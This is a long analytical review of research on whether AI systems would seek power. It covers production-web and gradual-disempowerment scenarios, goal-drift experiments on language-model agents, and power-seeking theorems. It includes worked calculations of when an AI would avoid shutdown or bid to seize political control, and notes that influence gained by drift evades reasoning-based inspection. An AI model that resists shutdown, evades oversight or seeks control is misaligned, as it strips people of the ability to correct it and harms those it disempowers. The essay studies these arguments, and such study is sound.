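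The story depends on very strong competition. One reader objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may rebel. The pressure to be fast also doesn't explain why the companies end up working against people, since a fully automated company that served its shareholders faithfully could join the same web and trade just as fast. The unreadable objectives in Critch's story have to explain that. If owners could check what their systems were aiming at, they could in principle keep the speed and avoid the disaster.

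Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well today largely because they need people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so companies depend on people both as workers and as customers. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does most of this work, the state can fund itself with taxes from AI companies and has less reason to listen to voters.

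Some evidence supports the part about taxes. Countries that rely on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them. The rest of the argument is an extrapolation from this to a world in which states hardly need people.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe a loop in which companies that gain from replacing workers use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws make them richer still. Using one part of society to repair another can backfire. For example, if people who have lost their wages live on government payments, the government gains more power over them at a time when they have less influence on it. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. None of this requires "a deliberate scheme or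 power-grab by AI systems", and it could happen even if every system did what its operator asked.

In a critique of these scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. A long pause in progress or an early political reaction would give people time to change course. Kulveit and colleagues expect such reactions to be weak, because a country that restricts AI gives up wealth and power to countries that don't.

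### Drifting into control and seeking it

In both accounts humans lose political control, but no single AI necessarily gains it. The companies in the production web can defy governments without governing anyone. The accounts therefore only weakly support the claim that a factory AI would end up ruling Earth, though humans might lose just as much.

An AI seeks control if it takes some action because the action leads towards control, and would not take it otherwise. It drifts into control if each action is worthwhile for some other reason and control is a by-product. The AI with a δ of 0.96 can illustrate both. It would lobby at a cost of 30 for a gain of 10 per period even if no government could ever be taken over. Now suppose it could buy a newspaper that costs 250 and also brings in 10 per period. Those gains are worth 240, so the AI would lose 10 and would not buy it. But if owning the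 newspaper would cut the cost of a bid for control from 1,000 to 400, a bid in the next period would be worth 80 more than it cost. That is worth about 77 now, so the AI buys the newspaper and is seeking control, even though it still chooses only one action at a time.

An AI can drift toward political control before it starts to seek it. While taking control would require too many resources to consider, the AI takes only steps that are worthwhile on their own. Once control becomes feasible, it starts to prepare for it. The early steps are hard to police because an inspector who could read the AI's reasoning at the lobbying stage would find nothing about taking over, since the AI would not yet be considering it. To prevent drift, somebody has to monitor how much influence the AI has, whatever its reasons for acquiring it.

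In Critch's fastest story, nobody is aiming at power at first. Automated organisations give away houses, cars and yachts so that homeowners won't support regulation, and later send armed drones to visit heads of state who are slow to agree to a deal. By then, at least some of the organisations are aiming at power.

### Would the target survive so many steps?

All six steps could take years, and the AI has reason to complete them only if it will still want paperclips at the end. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the usual argument that it would: an agent that cares only about maximising some quantity will never choose an action that it predicts would change its goal, because it would then stop maximising that quantity.

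Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject this argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They separate means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's goals, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's goals for good reasons. Bostrom and Omohundro rely only on means-rationality because they want their claims to hold for agents with any goal. The three philosophers argue that an agent can drop its goal without violating means-rationality.

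In one of their examples, slightly simplified by a critic, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. On the first day she has the goal and paints. On the second day she doesn't paint, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't neglecting the means to anything she wants. She doesn't seem to act irrationally at any moment, and they call this the timing problem.

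In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, the critic answers that there is such a moment, when the agent decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she can see that she won't get one without pressing the button. The paper already contains a reply, which is that she can't fail to achieve the goal while she still has it, and that once she has dropped it, the failure isn't hers. But as the critic points out, an agent is means-irrational if she doesn't take the necessary means to her goal, whether or not she ever counts as having failed.

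Much of the dispute depends on how an agent evaluates the future. Suppose the factory AI expects to make a million paperclips next year, but could change its goal to valuing grains of sand, of which its yard already holds a billion. If it judges next year by its current goal, it compares a million paperclips with none, and keeps that goal. If it judges next year by the goal it will have then, it compares a million paperclips with a billion grains of sand, and changes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) analyzes formal models of self-modifying agents and finds that an agent resists a change of goal when it evaluates the future by its current one.

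Southan replied that the paper doesn't depend on either way of counting and doesn't predict what an AI will do. He agrees that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and claims only that dropping the goal isn't irrational. This barely affects the factory scenario, because its AI is defined as picking whatever leads to the most paperclips, and dropping the goal leads to fewer. The paper is a stronger objection to the general claim that any rational agent will protect its goals. Even a committed maximiser might accept a change to its goal in special cases, for example if people were about to switch off every AI they found maximising paperclips.

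### Goal drift in language models

A goal can also change without anyone choosing to change it. Researchers have tested for this in language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, by giving a model a written goal and checking whether it keeps to that goal over a long task. The results are only indirect evidence about the factory AI, because an AI may drift more easily from a written goal than from one it learned in training.

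*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which four models from 2024 managed a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the fund's companies low, while emails and news stories pushed the models towards another, such as profit. The researchers measured the share of its budget that each model invested in line with its instructed goal, both with and without this pressure. A model that went from 80 per cent without the pressure to 60 per cent with it would get a drift score of 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

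All four models drifted. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Adding a few sentences with instructions to pursue this one goal and ignore the other removed most of the drift.

Another of their experiments is closer to the six steps. The models had to pursue profit first, as a means of cutting emissions later, and then switch back once the fund had grown large enough. They got worse at switching back the longer they had spent on profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds. But in the hardest version it failed to sell many of the wrong shares it already held, and scored 0.72 for this kind of inaction.

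The models seem to drift because they copy what they have been doing. They drifted much less when the researchers replaced the profit phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated word fragment. When the researchers replaced the model's own earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. Most of the correlations in this test were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues treat it as only suggestive.

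Newer models stick to their goals better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) used a similar trading simulation and found that most leading models kept to their goal under pressure. But when a model was given the record of a task in which a weaker model had already drifted, it often continued in the same direction. An AI that ran its factories and lobbying through many helpers of different quality could pick up their drift in this way.

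Long tasks can also fail completely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a confused loop, from which it rarely recovered.

An AI that lost its original goal might still seek political influence. Arike and colleagues designed the switching experiment to look for early signs of "intrinsification", in which an AI comes to treat a means, such as money or power, as a permanent goal. For example, a factory AI that had spent ten years gaining influence in order to make paperclips might stop caring about paperclips but keep gaining influence.

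## What has been proved about AI and the pursuit of power?

Researchers have proved that an ideal agent takes resources from anything it doesn't care about whenever it gains from doing so, and that for most possible goals, an agent does better by keeping its options open. They have not proved that such an agent would try to control a government. Most of the proofs also describe agents whose goals are unknown, whereas the scenario specifies the factory AI's goal.

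### Taking from what the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) contains one of the earliest formal results, and the one closest to the factory story. It describes an agent in a universe divided into regions. At each time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. A resource can be anything that widens the agent's choice of actions, including energy, materials and technology. The agent values each region according to its final state and picks the plan with the highest total value across all regions.

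The theorems rely on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a way of acting in a region that returns all the resources it uses and at some point yields extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually pay back the energy that went into making them. An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region is worth the same to it. The theorems cover three cases:

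- If the agent is indifferent to a region and a cheap lunch there fits with its best plan, at least one best plan extracts resources from the region.
- If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan extracts resources from the region.
- If the agent does care about the region, every best plan still extracts resources from it, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the agent could lose from any change to the region.

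Suppose the factory AI could demolish a town for its steel. Demolition uses energy worth 50 million paperclips and yields enough steel for 500 million, a net gain of 450 million. An AI that is indifferent to the town would demolish it, as would one that values the town as much as 300 million paperclips, but one that values it as much as 600 million would leave it standing.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also work through a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns that bit into an X, and it can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, but 1s in some regions count for more than those in others. If people live in a region with a weight of zero, and there are plenty of 0s elsewhere, every best plan burns all the bits in the people's region, or all but one. If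 the region's weight is above zero, the agent burns bits or sets them to 1 until at most one 0 remains there. In both cases, the agent changes the region to serve its own goal, regardless of what the people there would have preferred.

In this model, the agent can take resources from both Earth and space, which counters the common argument that a powerful AI would leave humans alone because space contains far more resources. The agent would spare Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible because an average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

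The agent in the model has advantages that no real AI would have. It knows what every action will do and can work out the best plan of any length. It is also outside the world it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's destruction only crudely. The model includes other agents only as features of a region whose reactions the agent can predict. This makes it hard to represent a government that notices the plan and organises against it, even though the political scenario depends on that possibility.

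Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the theorems but finds them unsurprising. An AI that cares nothing for humanity will not treat it well, just as Thorstad, who cares little about the welfare of coffee beans, grinds them every morning. Thorstad adds that the weight on the human region comes from outside the model. Designers could make this weight large, and the agent would then move resources into that region.

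A partial reply is that, in the toy universe, an agent that gives the human region a large weight still fills it with 1s, because that is what it values there. Designers would have to make the AI care about the right features of people's lives, and care a lot. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think human preferences are too complicated for this to happen by default, but Thorstad notes that their theorems don't support that claim. So the dispute is about how hard it is to give an AI good goals.

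### Keeping options open

Using these theorems requires knowing what the agent is indifferent to. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask what an agent would do if its goal could be almost anything.

The proofs use a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made one step at a time. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Each state carries a reward, and the agent discounts later rewards. The agent follows a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state. An optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

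A simple fork shows the main idea. The left path leads to one end state, and the right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose between two others. The agent stays forever in the end state it reaches and seeks only to maximize its long-run average reward, so rewards along the way don't matter. If the rewards of the three end states are drawn at random from the same range, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so going right is best two times in three. If the left path means being switched off and the right path leads to 99 different futures, going right is best 99 times in 100.

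Turner and colleagues count the ways rewards can be rearranged, so they don't need to assume that rewards are random. Three different rewards, such as 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the three end states, one on the left and two on the right, in six ways. The 5 is on the left in two of these and on the right in four, so most arrangements favour going right. The same is true of any other three different numbers. In their theorems, "most reward functions" means that, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many rearrangements favour the side with more options as favour the other side.

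The general theorem applies to two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. Suppose that, once the states are relabelled, everything the agent could do after the first action has a counterpart among the things it could do after the second. Then the second action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the first, at any discount factor.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Writing the discount factor as δ, as before, the power of a state *s* is

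(1 − δ) / δ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *V*(*s*) is the highest expected discounted total the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward of *s* itself. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can no longer affect where it already is. The factor in front turns a total into an average per period. The average is taken over the reward functions the agent might have.

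If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The junction on the right of the fork has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. A junction with 99 exits has a power of 0.99. These figures depend on which goals are likely, so if an agent is certain to want only to be switched off, being switched off is the state with the most power.

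Many models represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, and Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies will tend to avoid it. They also conjecture that agents that hardly discount the future tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". This conjecture would matter most for the political scenario, but they haven't proved it.

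The theorems are also about optimal policies, and training an AI doesn't guarantee an optimal one. In a 2022 follow-up that Thorstad quotes, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli suggest how the results might carry over to trained AIs. If different reward settings in training produce different internal goals, they argue, most settings would produce an AI that tends to seek power, though they call this speculation.

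### What random desires predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses random goals to test Bostrom's list of convergent goals and finds that most of the items fail. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. The numbers are drawn independently at random with the same average, and each is as likely to fall above that average as below it.

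In a single choice between two options, such desires are equally likely to favour either one. Sia is therefore no more likely to seize a steelworks than to leave it alone, even though a steelworks is useful for many purposes. Each set of desires that favours seizing it is matched by an equally likely set that favours leaving it alone.

Three biases appear when Sia has more options or faces a series of choices. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act's expected value is an average over its possible results, and averaging pulls it towards the middle. If the expected value of an act with one certain result has a spread of 1, that of an act with two equally likely results has a spread of about 0.71, and that of an act with four has a spread of 0.5. An act with a wider spread is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. The effect can be small, as in an illustration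 where Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. If she changes them, she gets the one future that follows, but if she keeps them, she gets the better of two. If the values of all three futures are drawn in the same way, keeping her desires is the better choice two times in three, by the same arithmetic as in the fork.

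The last bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends as soon as she takes one. The first day's prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten. This is very close to the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow disagrees that having more choices amounts to having power.

A bias towards options that leave more choices open is not the same as a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, random desires make her more likely to play, because playing opens up more later choices.

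Gallow doubts that any of these biases makes catastrophe likely. Trying to eliminate humanity might leave a great deal to chance, because the outcome would depend on how people responded. A world without people might also give Sia fewer decisions to make, since other agents tend to force decisions on her. And a bias can make an action more likely without making it likely. Somebody asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

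Gallow also argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could gain wealth and power with little sacrifice. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on the agent's desires, so nobody can say how large it would be without knowing them. That is a good answer for Sia, but it doesn't help with the factory AI, for which the only loss is fewer paperclips.

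### How strongly power attracts

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's 2024 paper. Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, and tries to state it more generally than Turner and colleagues did.

The agent moves through a decision tree with a finite number of final outcomes, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. A lottery is a list of these outcomes with a probability for each, and an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. The agent maximises expected utility, another name for expected value. Its goals are random in the weak sense that no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of values is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything.

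"A wider range" could mean several things, and Tarsney proves a result for each of four definitions.

| Position A gives more power than position B if | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| **Inclusion:** A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | More likely to choose A, but not certain to |
| **Interiority:** A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
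| **Permuted inclusion:** A would offer all of B's lotteries and others if one swapped the labels on some outcomes | At least as likely to choose A as B |
| **Permuted interiority:** A would extend B's range in every direction after such a swap | More likely to choose A, but not certain to |

Survival usually fits the definition by inclusion, because a dead agent has only one lottery available and a living agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Money and energy nearly fit the definition by interiority if they make the agent more effective at getting whatever it wants.

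Permuted inclusion gives the weakest result because extra options can be useless. In one of Tarsney's examples, option A leads to a further choice between two lotteries, while option B leads to only one. Both of A's lotteries make outcome 2 more likely and outcome 1 less likely than B's does, so an agent chooses A if it prefers outcome 2 and B if it prefers outcome 1. Each preference is equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to choose A.

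Gallow had warned that such results can be true but empty. If power means being able to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then of course it is useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney agrees that the mathematics is elementary, but points out that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to move to a position with more power in the sense of interiority. Tarsney also admits that real options seldom meet such demanding definitions, because nearly every choice rules something out.

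No definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents prefer. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two kinds of power. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the others are then equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, the results are as follows:

| The agent's values | Expected value if it can rule one outcome out | Expected value if it can make one outcome more likely |
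|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Which position gives an agent more useful power depends on its goals. If all outcomes but one would satisfy the agent, it wants protection from the bad one. If only one outcome would satisfy it, it wants a better chance of getting that outcome. A factory AI might face a similar choice between being able to veto new regulations and being able to get one large project approved.

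The ranking problem disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no position has a higher expected value for any maximiser. Near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that it would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless seeking it required large sacrifices or they could expect to do very well without it. In a world with many powerful agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power, we can infer much less from convergence about what an AI would do.

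One agent can gain power in this sense without anyone else losing it. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the topping. Political control is different because it means settling decisions despite opposition. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things, but leaves the mathematics to later work.

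### From useful to catastrophic

In the 2026 paper that defends the broader objection to instrumental convergence, Thorstad distinguishes three claims:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

Arguments that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence, such as Joe Carlsmith's, depend on the last of these, and the others are much weaker. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want to be paid, few would rob a bank for money, and almost nobody tries to rule the world.

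Thorstad then raises three objections to using the work of Turner and colleagues to support the catastrophic claim. One is that their theorems show that agents tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown, while only the unproved conjecture connects this to taking resources from others. Their measure of power is how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, whatever those are, so an agent could seek power in that sense in order to save the whales.

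Another objection is that the threat may be easy to remove. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that entering is the better choice under most reward functions.

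Turner and colleagues could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers would have a simple substitute for an off switch. Or they could answer that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this second answer, but if it is right, counting states is a poor way to predict what the agent will do, which weakens the original argument about shutdown too.

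Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. In his example, he meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street, and he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her, and if blackmail and murder were added as options, most rearrangements would favour a crime. But this doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing and moral reasoning rather than at random. If training gives an AI reasonable values in a similar way, counting rearrangements is weak evidence of what it will do.

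Defenders can reply that the rearrangements stand for our ignorance of what training produces. Tarsney argues that if most goals favour seeking power, and designers can't reliably check an AI's goals before releasing it, then they shouldn't be very confident that it won't seek power. The odds don't have to be high, since even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be alarming. Tarsney adds that an AI might be intrinsically averse to seeking power, but that someone who knows nothing about its goals should think an intrinsic attraction to power equally likely.

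This reply seems right, but it makes the argument depend less on the theorems and more on how hard it is to train and check an AI. Tarsney is unsure how hard that will be. Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong, as when an AI that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he thinks such examples come mostly from simple systems and fall far short of supporting the catastrophic claim.

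Thorstad also told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it answered no, because its goal would be to save lives. The answer suggests that the model understood the unstated limits on the goal, but it is weak evidence about what an AI would do with real tools during a long task.

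### Useful compared with what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. A natural answer is that the action makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this requires a baseline to compare against.

Comparing an action with not doing it can give the wrong result about whether the action promotes a goal. Suppose Artie will get a job if he writes to either the head of department or the dean, and he will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the head of department. Writing to the head of department guarantees him the job, but makes it no more likely than if he hadn't, because he would then have written to the dean. Sharadin solves this by always naming the alternative. Writing to the head of department promotes Artie's goal compared with writing to the college president, who would reject him, but not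 compared with writing to the dean.

The same question weakens the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Extreme resources serve almost any goal better than none, but an AI will rarely face only those two options, and a moderate amount often serves the goal just as well. A person who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin even suggests that a basic income for every agent, including AIs, would keep them from ever having to choose between extreme resources and none.

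Sharadin considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the goal. Someone who wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach promotes that goal with each grain they count. On this account, gaining resources doesn't promote a goal unless the resources are part of it. But then buying steel wire wouldn't promote paperclip-making until somebody made the clips, so this account seems a poor guide to what the factory AI would do.

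Examples of easy goals, such as buying gum, don't apply to an AI with an unbounded target, which a basic income wouldn't satisfy. But Sharadin also discusses open-ended goals, and argues that having extreme resources is different from pursuing them. Pursuing them may be harder than following a more modest plan, and may fail in worse ways. So an AI with an unbounded target could benefit from controlling a government and still do better by not trying to gain that control. The earlier table compares responses to a production limit in this way.

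### When the goal is known

The factory AI wants paperclips, so there is no need to ask what most agents would want. The theorems of Turner and colleagues formally apply to a known goal, but they show only that most rearrangements of its rewards would favour keeping options open. Some of those rearrangements describe an AI that would rather have no paperclips at all, so a result about most of them is no guide to what this AI would do.

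An argument from the AI's goal works better than the theorem. The factory AI would avoid being switched off if it expected fewer clips to be made without it. It would accept shutdown if its owner were about to replace it with an AI that made more clips. It would also stay out of Dreamland, however many states Dreamland had, because none of them contains a paperclip. Thorstad's objection therefore undermines the theorem but gives no reason to think this particular AI is safe.

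The bank-robbery example also doesn't apply to the factory AI. Thorstad has scruples that compete with his wish for money, but the AI has only one goal, so nothing competes with it. The example is better understood as a reason to doubt that anyone would end up with such an AI.

Power is also worth less once the goal is known. Under Tarsney's definitions, every extra lottery adds to an agent's power, but the factory AI benefits only from options that lead to more clips. Control over a country's pensions or school curriculum would give it more power without helping it make more clips, unless it could trade that control for something it needed. It has a reason to want a say over steel, land, electricity and its own shutdown. An argument that it would want full political control would have to show that it couldn't get or keep these things more easily by other means.

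The theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares fit this AI best, because it is indifferent to everything except paperclips. If taking control of a government returned the resources it used and made more paperclips possible than any plan without it, every best plan would involve extracting resources in that way or another. But the theorems assume that such an opportunity exists. Anyone who argues that the AI would seek political control still has to show that the attempt would return the resources it used.

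Tarsney's result about near-absolute power also needs some adjustment for an unbounded target. With a finite number of outcomes, there is always a best one, and all values can be placed on a scale from 0 to 1. An unbounded target has no best outcome, since one more clip is always better. If value grows without limit, there may not even be a best plan, because every plan could have a slightly better one. The result can still apply approximately if there is a physical limit on how many clips anyone could make.

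Even then, it doesn't establish how large a risk the AI would take. Suppose lawful production would yield a billion clips, near-absolute power would yield a million billion, and a failed bid for power would yield none. If value equals the number of clips, the AI would make the bid at any chance of success above one in a million. If the value of *n* clips is *n* / (*n* + 1,000,000), lawful production achieves 99.9 per cent of the highest possible value, so the AI would make the bid only if its chance of success were above about 99.9 per cent.

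## When would seizing control pay better than complying or trading?

For an AI that maximises expected value, a bid for control pays when the chance of success is high enough to make up for what a failure would cost. The condition is

chance of success > (value of complying − value of failing) / (value of control − value of failing)

Suppose the factory AI will make 100 units if it complies, 10,000 if it seizes control, and none if it tries and fails. If it values every unit equally, it would try whenever its chance of success exceeded the threshold of 100/10,000, or 1 per cent. It would therefore try even if it had a 98 per cent chance of being destroyed.

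Now suppose the AI values *n* units at the natural logarithm of 1 + *n*, so that each extra unit adds less value. Complying is then worth 4.62, control 9.21 and failing 0, so the threshold is about 50 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of winning, the first AI would try to seize control and the second would keep making its 100 units, although both have the same factory and the same opponents. How an AI values larger totals therefore matters as much as its abilities.

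A larger prize can still lead the second AI to seize control, because the logarithm has no upper limit. The table adds a third AI, whose value can never exceed 1.

| Value of *n* units | Threshold if control yields 10,000 | Threshold if control yields a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 1% | 0.00000001% |
| logarithm of 1 + *n* | 50.1% | 16.7% |
| *n* / (*n* + 100) | 50.5% | 50.0% |

The third AI is hard to tempt because complying already gives it half the maximum value it could reach. A ceiling protects people only if lawful production brings the AI reasonably close to it. If the AI valued *n* units at *n* / (*n* + 1,000,000), its lawful 100 units would be worth almost nothing, and the threshold for a prize of 10,000 would be back at about 1 per cent.

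### When people may switch the AI off

Complying is worth less to an AI that expects people to shut it down. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how much less, using a model in which an AI earns the same reward in every period and faces a fixed chance each period that people will permanently shut it down. The AI can remove that risk at any time by overpowering them, but doing so brings a one-off loss.

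Suppose an AI receives a reward of 1 per period, faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown each period and has a discount factor of 0.99. Complying is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. Overpowering people is worth 99 minus the output used to do it, so the AI does it if that takes less than about 49 periods of output. If people would never switch the AI off, complying would be worth 100, and it would leave them alone even if overpowering them used no output.

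Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds. If failure ended production, even an attempt that used no resources would need a 51 per cent chance of success. Avoiding shutdown is therefore a much weaker motive in this model than the hundredfold gain in the earlier example. The model also assumes that control makes the AI safer without increasing its output, whereas an AI with an unbounded target would usually want both safety and more output.

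### Carlsmith's conditions

The threshold rule describes only an AI that makes this kind of comparison. Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sets out what else has to be true in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

Some of his conditions concern agency. The AI has to be able to make plans, its plans have to determine what it does, and it has to stick to them long enough to carry them out. It also has to consider plans for seizing power. Other conditions concern motivation. The AI has to care about outcomes in the world, and over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. For example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no time to hack into extra computers, however useful they would be.

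The factory AI meets most of these conditions by definition. A stepwise AI has no fixed plan, but it judges every option by the same goal, which has much the same effect. Carlsmith expects ordinary commercial AI to meet most of the conditions too, because a good artificial employee would have to. He sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that count results over an unlimited time, though training could produce such an AI by accident.

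The remaining conditions concern incentives. Besides the chance of success, Carlsmith names four things that decide whether seizing power is rational for the AI:

- **Satisfaction:** how good its best option is if it doesn't seize power.
- **Ambition:** how much it values the power it would gain.
- **Inhibition:** how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way.
- **Failure aversion:** how much it dislikes the results of a failed attempt.

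His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50 per cent chance of getting away with $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false identity. Suppose her present job is worth 45 to her, life on the run with the money 100, and getting caught 0. She steals, because her chance of success is above the threshold of 45 per cent. If her dislike of lying and stealing takes 20 off the value of success, the threshold rises to 45/80, or about 56 per cent, and she keeps her job.

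The claim that power helps with almost any goal bears only on whether an AI would want power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes a similar point about costs, and adds that an AI may often gain more from specialised work than from a general strategy of seeking power. For the factory AI, this might mean designing a better wire-cutting machine instead of building influence with government ministers.

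Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover neglected these details because they assumed an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI can ignore the consequences of failure. Its inhibitions also matter less, since it can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. A slight preference for having control would then be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would be in this position, especially if progress were very fast, but doesn't think it obvious, because slightly weaker AIs would already exist and people could use them to improve security and monitor the new one.

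### An AI that needs a stronger AI

Gaining power might require the factory AI to build something it can't control. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) that this could stop the AI from seeking power.

He starts with a "jungle" economy, in which the strong take what they want from the weak. Each person owns some resources and has a strength from 0 to 1. The AI begins with no strength but can buy it, and each addition costs at least as much as the last. With strength *y*, the AI can take everything owned by people whose strength is below *y*.

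Suppose people own 10 million tonnes of steel, spread evenly across strengths from 0 to 1, and an AI can take the steel of anyone weaker than itself. If reaching strength *y* uses 4*y*² million tonnes, each increase in strength brings in more steel than it uses, and the AI continues until it has taken everything. If it uses 10*y*² million tonnes, the AI stops at a strength of 0.5, having taken the steel of the weaker half. Gans adds that an AI starting from nothing has to make each increase using steel it has already taken. This stepwise version of the scenario works only if the first increases require almost no steel.

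Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in power. To gain power, the paperclip AI would therefore have to switch on an AI whose goal was power. That AI would become stronger and take the paperclip AI's resources, leaving it with no paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches on the power-seeking AI. It does switch on AIs that research better ways of making clips, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. It gets its steel by voluntary trade, and people are no worse off for its existence.

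Gans discusses two ways this could fail. A single AI might be able to improve itself and keep its goal, so that it needs no separate specialist. Or it might be better than people at giving another AI exactly the goal it wants. Gans doubts that this second ability would help much, because a power-seeking helper could never be completely sure that its work was finished. It might go on gathering power with resources that the paperclip AI wanted for clips. In a shorter account of the model, Gans writes that Bostrom's catastrophe could still happen if AIs can "just do it", or can solve the control problem "with perfect confidence".

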